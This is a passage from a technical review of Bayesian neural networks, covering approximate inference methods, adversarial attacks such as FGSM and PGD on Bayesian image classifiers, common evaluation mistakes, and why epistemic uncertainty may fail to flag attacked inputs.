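A linear model with two weights shows how treating the weights as independent distorts the uncertainty estimate. Suppose that the two input features nearly always rise and fall together. The training data then determine the sum $w_1 + w_2$ well but hardly constrain how it divides between the two weights. Let each weight have a posterior variance of 1, with a correlation of −0.9 between them. The exact variance of the prediction is 0.2 for an ordinary input $(1, 1)$ and 3.8 for the unusual input $(1, -1)$. The independent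 Gaussians closest to this posterior in KL divergence have a variance of 0.19 each, which gives a predictive variance of 0.38 for both inputs. The approximation therefore loses the 19-fold difference in variance that distinguishes the unusual input from the ordinary one.

Mean-field inference, usually described as underestimating uncertainty, can also overestimate it. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show this for Bayesian linear regression in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. The method underestimates the variance of the weights, but if it also underestimates the predictive variance in some directions, it must overestimate it in others, namely those in which the training data concentrate. For test points that resemble the training data, its predictive variance is on average too large. This makes unusual inputs harder to identify by their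 uncertainty, although the proof covers only linear models.

Very wide networks can fail more completely. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) fitted networks with one hidden layer to 500 noisy data points. With 1,000 or more sigmoid units, the mean-field network's predictions fell back to the prior, as if it had not been trained on any data. Networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, a)$ for an input $a$, did not have this problem.

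### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was originally a technique for reducing overfitting. At every training step, it switches off a random subset of the network's units by setting their outputs to zero. It is normally turned off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. To classify an image, they draw $T$ random masks, each a list of units to switch off, run the image through the network once per mask, and average the $T$ predictions. They measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the predictions disagree.

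The Bayesian reading treats each mask as a draw of the weights. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting to zero the column of weights that carries its output to the next layer, so a random mask turns the trained weight matrix $M$ into a random matrix $W$:

$$W = M \cdot \text{diag}(z), \qquad z_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

Gal and Ghahramani showed that the ordinary training loss for dropout has the form of a variational objective. The cross-entropy under a random mask estimates the fit term, and weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, corresponds to the divergence from a Gaussian prior. The posterior being approximated is that of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that defines a distribution over functions. On this account, anyone who had trained a network with dropout had already done approximate Bayesian inference.

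The method is popular because it needs no extra parameters or changes to training, it works on existing dropout networks, and the $T$ passes can run in parallel. In one demonstration, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested them far outside the training period. With dropout switched off, the network confidently predicted a senseless value. Switching dropout on did not correct the prediction, but it produced a wide uncertainty estimate.

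Researchers have disputed ever since how Bayesian this is. Ghahramani himself helped find a gap in the derivation. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) point out that the masks put all the probability on isolated points in weight space, while a posterior built on a Gaussian prior gives zero probability to any single point. The KL divergence between the two is therefore undefined. Earlier work had suggested either blurring each point into a narrow Gaussian or restricting both distributions to a fine grid. Hron and colleagues proved that, after subtracting a constant that grows to infinity, both repairs lead in the limit to the same objective, which they named the quasi-KL divergence. This gives the training loss a firmer justification, but it doesn't establish whether minimising that loss gives a good approximation to the posterior.

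Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that the method is essentially non-Bayesian. They fitted a model with ten weights, for which dropout allows $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ functions. The true function wasn't among them, so the approximation gave it zero probability. Whatever the shape of the real posterior, dropout allows only the trained weights and copies of them with some entries set to zero, so the many peaks that some see as a strength of dropout are an artefact. The user also picks the dropout rate by hand, often to maximise accuracy, and the rate strongly affects how much the predictions vary between passes.

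The complaint about zero probability seems to me the weaker one in practice. A real network has a huge number of possible dropout masks, and a detector uses their predictions, which could still vary more where the network should be less certain. Experiments have to settle whether they do. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained models on points from a wavy curve with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network sampled with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while dropout's uncertainty stayed nearly constant. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starting points gave a more sensible pattern, but required training several networks. These were small regression problems, and Djupskås and colleagues ask for further experiments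 before anyone rejects the method.

### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

For shallow networks there is a proof that both methods can fail in this way. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. When the output weights vary independently of one another, and the first-layer weights are fixed, the variance of the output is

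$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \text{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \text{Var}[b]$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, and $b$ is the output bias. Each term in the sum is a convex function of $x$, meaning that it curves upwards or stays flat, and so the whole sum is convex too. A convex function can't have a bump between two low points. If a dropout network of this kind is certain at two training clusters, it must be certain everywhere on the line between them. (This assumes that dropout leaves the input features alone, as it often does.) Independent Gaussian weights obey a looser limit. On certain lines through the input space, the variance at a point in between can't exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends.

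A better optimiser or a different prior can't remove these limits, since they follow from the form of $q$. Foong and colleagues also checked that the exact posterior doesn't share them. On a data set with two clusters, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed much more uncertainty between the clusters than near them, while Bayes by Backprop and dropout were as confident between the clusters as at the data.

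Depth removes this limit in principle, because with two hidden layers both kinds of $q$ can approximate any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired. Training doesn't necessarily find such a solution, however, and in experiments the same overconfidence often persisted in deeper networks. Image classifiers are deep, so their uncertainty estimates depend on which solution training finds, which the theorem doesn't establish.

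### Sampling, Laplace and function-space methods

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from the posterior without assuming its shape. It treats a weight setting as the position of a particle on a landscape whose valleys are the probable settings. Each round gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects its final position. Every step uses the gradient over the whole training set. The accept-or-reject step corrects for the errors these finite steps introduce. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) treats this correction as central to the method because it separates HMC from gradient-based optimisation. If the process runs for long enough, the accepted settings are draws from the true posterior.

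Running HMC for long enough takes a great deal of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on a 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier using 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each draw took 70,248 steps. They ran three separate runs, or chains, with 290 draws in each, which together took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data in ordinary training. Feng and colleagues put the practical limit for HMC at a few hundred thousand weights.

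Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a sampler that needs less computation. Each step uses only a small batch of the training data. As *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes, SGLD adds calibrated random noise to each step of ordinary training, so the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at one point. According to Izmailov and colleagues, the draws are biased because the method omits the accept-or-reject step and because the random choice of batches adds further noise.

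The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained in the ordinary way. It fits a quadratic function to the log-posterior around the trained weights $\hat{w}$, which amounts to a Gaussian centred there:

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat{w},\, A^{-1}), \qquad A = -\nabla^2 \log p(w \mid D)\big|_{w=\hat{w}}$$

The weights vary less in directions where the log-posterior curves more sharply. Unlike Bayes by Backprop, the full version captures correlations between weights. It is still local, so *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) counts it as biased. The formula also assumes that $\hat{w}$ is a true peak, with the log-posterior falling away in every direction. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) notes that this isn't so in practice, and that reparameterising the same network changes the result. A common variant replaces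 the network with its linear approximation around $\hat{w}$ when making predictions. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), this linearised version represented the uncertainty between clusters far better than mean-field inference, though it doesn't scale as well.

Function-space variational inference (FSVI) addresses the difficulty of interpreting a distribution over weights. In an example from Foong and colleagues, a seemingly harmless standard Gaussian prior on every weight gives outputs with a standard deviation of about 1,000 in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units. FSVI applies the variational objective to the functions the network can compute, so the divergence term compares predictions instead of weights. Feng and colleagues treat it as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates in image classification. It is still an approximation, because distributions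 over functions are no easier to handle exactly than distributions over weights.

### How close the approximations come

Izmailov and colleagues compared methods that need less computation with their HMC draws on CIFAR-10. They measured how often each method predicts the same class as HMC, and the total variation distance between the method's class probabilities and HMC's. This distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The top row compares one HMC chain with the other two. The last column gives results on test images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions.

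| Method | Accuracy | Same class as HMC | Total variation | Same class as HMC, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% |
| 50 separately trained networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% |

Bayes by Backprop was the furthest from HMC of the approximations tested. Even a plain ensemble, which is not designed to follow Bayes' rule, was closer. Bayes by Backprop was also more confident than HMC. All the methods moved further from HMC on corrupted images, and altered inputs are where people most want the uncertainty to be right. The comparison did not include dropout, the Laplace approximation or FSVI.

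Approximating the posterior more closely did not make a network more robust to corruption. HMC classified 70.9 percent of the corrupted images correctly, about the same as one ordinary network and well below SGLD's 78.8 percent. HMC was slightly better than the ensemble at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from those of other data sets. When the other images were photographs of house numbers, HMC had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the ensemble.

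HMC is a reference only if it has converged, and nobody can prove that it has. In Izmailov and colleagues' tests, the chains hadn't fully mixed in weight space, although they agreed closely on about 91 percent of the predicted probabilities. On Sheinkman and Wade's small regression problem, HMC gave more accurate predictions than mean-field inference but greatly underestimated their uncertainty. Outside the range of the training data, its intervals almost never contained the true curve. Sheinkman and Wade suspect that the chains explored too little of the posterior.

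Sampling now works on much larger networks, though not with full HMC. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, collect results for samplers that use small batches. The networks range from one with 11 million weights to the language model Llama 3, where 218 million of the 8 billion weights were sampled. One of these samplers comes from *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026), which tested it on an 11-million-weight image classifier and a 22-million-weight vision transformer. On the smaller network it reached 91 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 90 percent for an ensemble, and gave the correct classes somewhat higher probability. Sommer and Rügamer, who advocate sampling, report that it now takes about as long as ordinary training, although prediction can require up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single network. They acknowledge that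 no one can guarantee convergence at this scale. Their comparisons also measure the quality of the predictions, not closeness to the posterior, and there is no HMC run on networks of this size to compare with.

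## Applying the method to a network with random weights

FGSM uses one gradient per image, but every weight setting drawn from a Bayesian network gives a different gradient. Brightening a pixel may make some of the sampled networks less confident in the correct class and others more confident. Even an attacker with white-box access doesn't know which weights the defender will draw at test time. The attacker can submit only one image, so they must combine the gradients into a single direction.

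### Which loss to differentiate

A Bayesian network classifies by its predictive mean, so the attacker should raise the loss of the predictive mean. Let $p_i$ be the probability that sampled network $i$ gives the correct class, and let $L_i = -\log p_i$ be that network's own loss. With $M$ networks, the loss of the mean is

$$L_{\text{mean}} = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i\Big)$$

Rawat and colleagues derive its gradient, which has two equivalent forms:

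$$\nabla_x L_{\text{mean}} = -\frac{\sum_i \nabla_x p_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,\nabla_x L_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

A tempting alternative is to compute each network's loss gradient separately and average the results:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \nabla_x L_i = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \frac{\nabla_x p_i}{p_i}$$

This average divides each network's contribution by that network's own $p_i$, so a network that gives the correct class a low probability gets more weight.

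Suppose that two sampled networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class, so the predictive mean is 0.5. The gradient of the predictive mean's loss is $-(\nabla p_1 + \nabla p_2)$, which weights the two networks equally. The average of the separate gradients is $-(0.56\,\nabla p_1 + 5\,\nabla p_2)$, which gives nine times as much weight to the network that already misclassifies the input. Yet reducing that network's probability from 0.1 to zero would lower the predictive mean by only 0.05, while reducing the other network's probability to zero would lower it by 0.45.

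The two gradients can even have opposite signs. If brightening a pixel changes $p_1$ at a rate of −0.4 and $p_2$ at a rate of +0.1, the predictive mean falls. The loss of the mean then has a gradient of +0.3, so FGSM brightens the pixel. The average of the separate gradients is −0.28, so an attacker who uses it darkens the pixel and makes the correct class more probable.

Averaging the gradients is equivalent to attacking the average loss, which can rise a lot with little effect on the prediction. If $p_2$ drops from 0.1 to 0.001, the average loss rises from 1.20 to 3.51, but the predictive mean only falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Feng and colleagues therefore treat averaging gradients as the weaker attack whenever the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is.

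This matters more when the sampled networks disagree. When they all classify a clean image confidently, every $p_i$ is close to 1, so the weights in the formula are nearly equal and the two gradients are almost the same. This may be why Rawat and colleagues, who took a single step from clean MNIST digits, found that the networks' uncertainty behaved similarly under both versions. The problem is more likely to affect PGD, because after a few steps some networks misclassify the image while others still classify it correctly.

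*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) points out that the gradient of the loss of the mean is a ratio of two averages over the posterior, so replacing both with sample averages gives a biased estimate. The paper removes the bias by choosing a sample size at random, computing the estimate with all the samples and with each half of them, and reweighting the differences so that the errors cancel on average. FGSM on a single correct class doesn't need this correction, because the denominator is positive and can't change the gradient's sign, and the sample average estimates the numerator without bias. The correction matters for attacks that aim at a whole distribution over classes, since each class then has its own denominator.

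### The procedure and the number of samples

For an averaged prediction, FGSM goes as follows:

1. Draw $M$ weight settings from the posterior or its approximation. For Monte Carlo dropout, draw $M$ random masks.
2. Run the image through each network and apply the softmax function to its logits.
3. Average the $M$ sets of probabilities.
4. Take the negative logarithm of the averaged probability for the correct class.
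5. Backpropagate this one number through the average and through all $M$ networks to the pixels.
6. Take the sign of each pixel's gradient and complete the step as for an ordinary network.

PGD repeats this procedure at every step, and the computation per step grows in proportion to $M$. Rawat and colleagues used 100 samples for the gradient and another 100 for the prediction. Feng and colleagues used 100 samples for the prediction but only 10 per attack step, and found that the attack didn't need more.

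With too few samples, the estimated gradient has the wrong sign at some pixels. If a pixel's gradient varies between networks with a standard deviation four times its mean, and the variation is roughly Gaussian, the sign is wrong 40 percent of the time with one sample, 21 percent with ten and less than 1 percent with 100. But pixels like this contribute little to the loss, and a handful of samples is enough to find the right sign for a pixel with a large and consistent gradient. PGD can also draw new weights at every step, so 40 steps with ten samples each use 400 draws.

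It takes much less computation to replace all the random weights with their posterior means and attack the resulting ordinary network. Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) tested this on mean-field networks in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*. One FGSM step on the mean-weight network was about as damaging as a step with five posterior samples on MNIST, or with seven on FashionMNIST. On MNIST it took 88 milliseconds per batch, compared with 366 for five samples. The method didn't work for PGD, whose repeated steps fitted the perturbation too closely to the mean-weight network. The networks tested were poor classifiers, with 95.6 percent accuracy on clean MNIST images and 72 percent on FashionMNIST, so the equivalent number of samples may be different for more accurate networks.

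### Errors that make an attack look weak

A network's accuracy can stay high under attack because the network is robust or because the attack is faulty. Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind several claims that Bayesian networks resist attack, and found mistakes that had weakened the attacks. Most of these mistakes come from using software written for ordinary networks.

An ordinary classifier usually outputs logits, so attack libraries apply softmax inside the loss. A Bayesian network has to apply softmax before averaging its predictions, so it already outputs probabilities. If the library applies softmax again, it turns (0.99, 0.01) into about (0.73, 0.27). With ten classes, even a probability of 1 becomes about 0.23.

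With two classes, mistakenly applying softmax a second time does not by itself change the FGSM perturbation. The correct class's probability after the second softmax is an increasing function of its probability after the first, so the gradient changes in size but keeps the same sign at every pixel. FGSM and each step of PGD use only the sign.

With three or more classes the direction can change. If $\bar p_c$ is the averaged probability of class $c$ and $q_c$ is the result of the second softmax, the gradient becomes

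$$-\nabla_x \bar p_y + \sum_c q_c\, \nabla_x \bar p_c$$

The correct gradient, $-\nabla_x \bar p_y / \bar p_y$, depends only on the correct class, while the gradient after a double softmax also includes the pixel's effect on the wrong classes. Suppose that the averaged probabilities are 0.5 for the correct class and 0.3 and 0.2 for the others, and that brightening a pixel changes them at rates of −0.01, −0.49 and +0.50. The attacker should brighten the pixel, but the gradient after a double softmax is −0.006, so FGSM darkens it. This pixel barely affects the correct class, so the error weakens the attack only slightly, although an image may have many such pixels.

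A double softmax can also shrink the gradient. With the correct loss, the gradient includes a division by the probability of the class in question, which keeps it from vanishing when that probability is tiny. The second softmax removes this division. This affects targeted attacks most, because the attacker's chosen wrong class usually starts with a probability near zero. The sign step uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient causes no harm unless the computer rounds it to zero.

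Logits that are too large can make FGSM fail. If the largest logit exceeds all the others by 200, the other classes have probabilities of around $10^{-87}$. This is far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, so the computer stores them as zero. The gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, and FGSM returns the image unchanged, even though the network is no harder to fool than before.

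Feng and colleagues found very large logits in the networks of Carbone and colleagues, who had reported high accuracy under FGSM. They divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the altered images on the original network. In a two-class network, this reduces a logit gap of 200 to 2, so the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12 and the gradient is usable. The division does not change the class each sampled network predicts, but it changes how much each network counts in the average. Däubener and colleagues met the same problem in their own networks and switched to a loss that compares the logits directly, without a softmax.

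Two mistakes together can hide nearly all of a network's weakness. Feng and colleagues found that code by Wicker and colleagues applied the softmax twice and averaged gradients. With both errors, an HMC network appeared to keep 40 percent accuracy on FashionMNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Without them, Feng and colleagues reported an accuracy of around 6 percent.

**Attacking a single random network.** If the attacker computes the gradient from only one draw of the weights, the perturbation is fitted to that network and may not fool the others. The attack is then close to a transfer attack, even though the attacker has full access to the model. Zhang and colleagues proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust, but their code computed the gradient from a single draw and also applied the softmax twice. Feng and colleagues averaged the probabilities from 20 samples instead and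 removed the extra softmax. The network's MNIST accuracy under FGSM then dropped from 44 to 24 percent at $\epsilon = 0.16$, and from 25 to 9 percent at 0.3.

A batch normalisation layer rescales each unit's activations using their mean and spread. During training it computes these from the current batch of images, and afterwards it should use fixed values stored during training. If it stays in training mode, the prediction for one image depends on which other images are in the batch. In a batch of only attacked images, the layer subtracts any shift the attack has caused in all of them, which can hide part of the damage. It also puts clean and attacked batches on different scales, so a detector may distinguish the batches rather than the images.

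This mistake is easy to make with Monte Carlo dropout, because dropout has to stay random at test time. Some software uses one switch for dropout and batch normalisation, so turning dropout on also puts batch normalisation into training mode. Feng and colleagues found this problem in Smith and Gal's code.

**Unsuitable step sizes.** Unlike FGSM, PGD has a separate step size, which should be well below $\epsilon$. The code of Zhang and colleagues set it to 10,000 or more. After such a step, clipping puts every pixel with a nonzero gradient at exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ from its original value. Later steps can switch these pixels between the two extremes but can't give them a smaller change. Feng and colleagues reduced the step size to a tenth of $\epsilon$. A step can also be too small. For example, ten steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by at most 0.1, even if the limit is 0.3.

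### Recommended checks

From these cases Feng and colleagues draw seven recommendations for anyone testing a Bayesian network:

1. Use the strongest attack that suits the model, which for a random network means attacking the loss of the averaged prediction.
2. Make sure that the loss doesn't apply a second softmax.
3. Fix all normalisation layers, but keep dropout and other random components switched on.
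4. Monitor the gradients throughout the attack. When the target is accuracy, they should never vanish to zero.
5. Increase $\epsilon$ and see whether the network eventually fails. If it does, look for gradients that are hiding its weakness at smaller limits. If it still holds, attack an ordinary network with weights taken from the posterior, or several fixed samples.
6. If PGD fails, try AutoAttack, a standard collection of several different attacks.
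7. Design the attack for the whole system. If the system rejects uncertain inputs, attack the uncertainty as well as the prediction.

Raising the limit to $\epsilon = 0.5$ is a useful test because the attack can then turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier can tell such images apart, so if accuracy stays high, the attack must be faulty. Monitoring the gradients catches oversized logits directly, but it would not catch an attack on a single random network, whose gradients look normal. The step size isn't on the list and needs a separate check.

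These checks rule out only some of the ways a search can fail, so they cannot prove that a network is robust. A robust network withstands every perturbation within the limit, including any the search missed.

### Attacking each sampled network separately

Researchers still apply FGSM to Bayesian networks in different ways. In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) attack each sampled network separately rather than the averaged prediction. They propose a family of priors that divides a shared variance unevenly among the weights entering each hidden unit, so that most weights end up close to zero. They trained networks with 16 hidden units to classify breast tumours as malignant or benign from 30 measurements, and sampled the weights with a form of HMC.

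Arnstad and colleagues use two measures from *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019). Let $T$ be the set of allowed inputs around a test point $x^*$. The first, $p_1$, is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior has class probabilities at some input in $T$ that differ from those at $x^*$ by more than a threshold $\delta$. The second, $p_2$, is the probability that it assigns some input in $T$ a different class from $x^*$. Arnstad and colleagues run FGSM on each sampled network and count how often it causes these changes. They call an outcome safe if $p_2$ is 0, unsafe if it is 1, and partially safe in between.

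| Prior | Safe | Partially safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| Horseshoe (an existing prior that also shrinks most weights) | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| Dirichlet Student's t | 76% | 21% | 3% |

These figures describe each sampled network separately, under a perturbation made for that network, but a real attacker has to submit one image to all of them. If half the networks fail only when a certain feature rises, and the other half only when it falls, $p_2$ is 1, but there may be no single input that makes the average prediction wrong. The average can also be wrong when most of the networks are right. Suppose that, under some perturbation, three of five networks give the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.55, and the other two give it 0.01. The predictive mean is then 0.33, so the system picks the wrong class.

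If the sampled networks all assign $x^*$ to the same class, and no input in $T$ changes the class that any of them predicts, then no input in $T$ changes the class predicted by their average. FGSM cannot establish that no such input exists, because it tries only one perturbation per network and may miss others that work. Cardelli and colleagues checked each sampled network with formal verification, which determines whether a harmful input exists anywhere in $T$. If FGSM replaces verification, the estimates of $p_1$ and $p_2$ tend to be too low, because a network is counted as "safe" whenever that one attack fails.

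The number of sampled networks also limits the precision. The Chernoff bound, which Cardelli and colleagues use, guarantees with 95 percent confidence that an estimate from 100 networks is within 0.14 of the true probability. With 4,000 networks, the margin is 0.02. Arnstad and colleagues report both sample sizes for the same experiment, 100 in the description of the method and 4,000 with the results.

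Cardelli and colleagues intended their measures not to depend on how the sampled networks are combined into a decision. This makes the measures suitable for comparing posteriors. Arnstad and colleagues use them this way, and their results suggest that the Student's t version of the prior produces networks that are individually harder to fool with a one-step attack. But a Bayesian classifier's accuracy under attack and its total uncertainty both depend on the predictive mean, which neither measure uses.

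## How a prediction can change while the uncertainty stays low

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of total uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the sampled networks, so it is low whenever they agree, even if they are wrong. A perturbation that pushes all of them towards the same wrong class therefore changes the prediction without creating disagreement. For a linear classifier, we can use simple arithmetic to work out when this happens and when a perturbation raises the uncertainty instead.

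### A classifier with 784 features

Suppose a two-class classifier has the logit $w \cdot x$ and 784 features, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit. Under its posterior, the weights are independent Gaussians, each with a mean of either +0.05 or −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The logit for a given input is then Gaussian, with mean $m = \mu \cdot x$ and variance $v = 0.05^2\,\|x\|^2$, where $\mu$ is the vector of mean weights and $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of the input's squared features. Suppose an input has $\|x\|^2 = 100$ and a mean logit of +2, and the positive class is correct. The logit's variance is 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5 and nearly every sampled network gives a positive logit.

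The predictive mean is the average of $1/(1+e^{-z})$ over this Gaussian. It has no exact formula, but Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a standard one called the probit approximation:

$$\bar p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}$$

The more the logit varies between networks, the closer $s$ is to zero and the closer the probability is to one half. Here $s$ is 1.91, and the probability of the correct class is 0.87.

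FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.1$ moves every feature by 0.1 against the sign of its mean weight. If we ignore clipping, the mean logit falls by $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 784 = 3.92$, to −1.92. The squared length of the input hardly changes (it goes from 100 to 99.84), so the variance stays at about 0.25. The wrong class now has a predicted probability of 0.86, nearly as high as the right class had before the attack.

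The sampled networks still agree after the attack because it shifts all their logits by almost the same amount. Across the posterior, the shift has a mean of 3.92 and a standard deviation of only 0.14. The mean weights all contribute in the same direction, so their effects add up across the 784 features, while the effects of the random parts of the weights mostly cancel.

Now suppose that the training data leave some combinations of weights undetermined, and that the posterior keeps a variance of 1 in those directions. Suppose also that 4 of the attack's squared length of 7.84 lies in those directions. The mean weights now differ in size, but their absolute values have the same sum as before, so the mean logit still drops to −1.92. The logit's variance rises to about 4.25, and the predicted probability of the wrong class is only 0.76. The table compares the three inputs, with uncertainties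 in nats. Its last three columns come from numerical integration.

| Input | Mean logit | Variance | Probability of predicted class | Networks choosing the right class | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +2 | 0.25 | 0.87 (right) | nearly all | 0.38 | 0.013 |
| Attacked, determined directions only | −1.92 | 0.25 | 0.86 (wrong) | almost none | 0.40 | 0.014 |
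| Attacked, partly in undetermined directions | −1.92 | 4.25 | 0.76 (wrong) | 18% | 0.55 | 0.19 |

An ambiguous clean input with a mean logit of 1.2 would also have a total uncertainty of about 0.55, so a detector that uses total uncertainty can't separate it from the attacked input in the bottom row. But the clean input's epistemic uncertainty would be only 0.02, and no clean input of this length that lies in the determined directions exceeds about 0.03. The epistemic score would therefore detect the attack in the bottom row, though neither score would detect the one in the middle row.

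Averaging over the posterior doesn't prevent the error in either case. With a Gaussian posterior, the averaged probability crosses one half where the mean logit crosses zero, so every perturbation that makes the mean-weight classifier wrong also makes the Bayesian one wrong. Kristiadi and colleagues present this as an advantage, since making a trained network Bayesian then doesn't reduce its accuracy. Under attack, however, the Bayesian classifier can improve on the ordinary one only by being less confident.

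The same formula applies approximately to a deep two-class network. The mean logit becomes the output of the network with its weights set to their means, and the variance becomes $d^\top \Sigma\, d$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights and $d$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Kristiadi and colleagues use this approximation to show that a Gaussian over the weights keeps the confidence of a ReLU network below a fixed ceiling, however far an input lies from the data. The ceiling gives little protection against adversarial examples, because attacked images stay close to the data and the ceiling can be high. In the example above, the confidence approaches 0.998 as the clean input is scaled up without limit.

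### What decides whether the networks disagree

The change in the mean logit depends on the mean weights, while the change in variance depends on how uncertain the posterior is in the direction of the perturbation. An attack raises the uncertainty only if it moves the input in a direction in which the training data didn't vary.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and the second is exactly twice as bright as the first in every training image. The labels then determine only the combination $w_1 + 2w_2$ of the two weights. With a prior centred on zero, the mean weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. They have the same sign, so FGSM changes both pixels by the same amount. This breaks the brightness ratio found in the training images, and the sampled networks respond differently to the change. If the two pixels had always been equally bright, the mean weights would be equal and FGSM would preserve the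 pattern. For the same reason, part of the attack in the 784-feature example can fall in undetermined directions only if the mean weights differ in size.

A step along the gradient itself would change the two pixels in the ratio 1 to 2 and create no extra disagreement. This holds for any linear classifier with such a prior, if the clean input follows the patterns in the training data. In this simple setting, any large rise in uncertainty under FGSM comes from taking the sign of the gradient, which changes weak and strong features by the same amount. An attacker who limits the Euclidean length of the change, rather than the change to each pixel, would avoid this rise.

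Real image sets contain many such patterns. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson et al., 2021) gives the example of pixels near the edge of an MNIST image, which are black in every training digit. In a fully connected network, the first-layer weights on these pixels are multiplied by zero for every training image, so they don't affect the training loss and their posterior is the same as their prior. The result extends to any linear relation that holds throughout the training set. Ordinary training with weight decay drives the weights that the data leave undetermined to zero, so the trained network ignores those input directions.

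Experiments with HMC on MNIST confirmed this. Along directions in which the images barely vary, the sampled weights had almost exactly the spread of the prior, while an ordinary network's weights were close to zero. Noise in the 50 directions of least variation reduced the accuracy of the HMC average but hardly affected the ordinary network. Noise in the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights across the whole image, so black edge pixels alone don't leave a weight undetermined. Their weights can be undetermined if the pixels within small patches of the image follow a fixed relation.

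Arce and colleagues tested the opposite kind of attack, which tries to raise the uncertainty of a Bayesian linear regression. Their synthetic data had two features, and the attacker wanted to quadruple the predictive variance without changing the mean. With 1,000 training points and independent features, a perturbation of length 2 could not change the variance. A perturbation of the same length did raise it when the features had a correlation of about 0.98. Attacks also had some effect with independent features and only ten training points. With plentiful and varied data, even an attacker who wants to raise the uncertainty may be unable to, and one who only wants to change the prediction need not worry about being detected.

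### Why narrow approximations hide attacks

An approximate posterior can be narrow in directions that the data did not determine, which makes the sampled networks agree where they should not. Izmailov and colleagues point out that ensembles of separately trained networks and Monte Carlo dropout both behave much like ordinary training. Every network in an ensemble has weights near zero in the undetermined directions, so a perturbation there barely changes any of their outputs. Dropout training uses a penalty similar to the one in ordinary training, and a weight close to zero stays close to zero under every dropout mask.

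Bayes by Backprop can preserve the uncertainty of a single weight but hide that of a combination of weights. If a weight never affects the training loss, the divergence term alone determines its distribution, which at the optimum has the full spread of the prior. But treating the weights as independent can hide the uncertainty of a combination of them, as it did in the earlier linear model with two correlated features. If the true posterior in the two-pixel example has a variance of 0.0025 in the determined direction and 1 in the other, the closest independent Gaussians have a variance of only about 0.01 in the undetermined direction. An attack with a squared length of 4 in such directions would then add about 0.04 to the variance of the logit instead of 4, and the wrong class would again get a probability of 0.86.

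A drawback of a wide posterior is that the sampled networks also respond at random to harmless changes. In one comparison that Izmailov and colleagues cite, HMC classified 44 percent of heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 69 percent for an ordinary network of the same design. They propose a prior that gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training images don't vary, which substantially improved accuracy on noisy images. Their tests used accidental corruption rather than attacks. By the arithmetic above, the prior would also remove disagreement among the networks that could have revealed an attack.

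### Networks that make the same mistake

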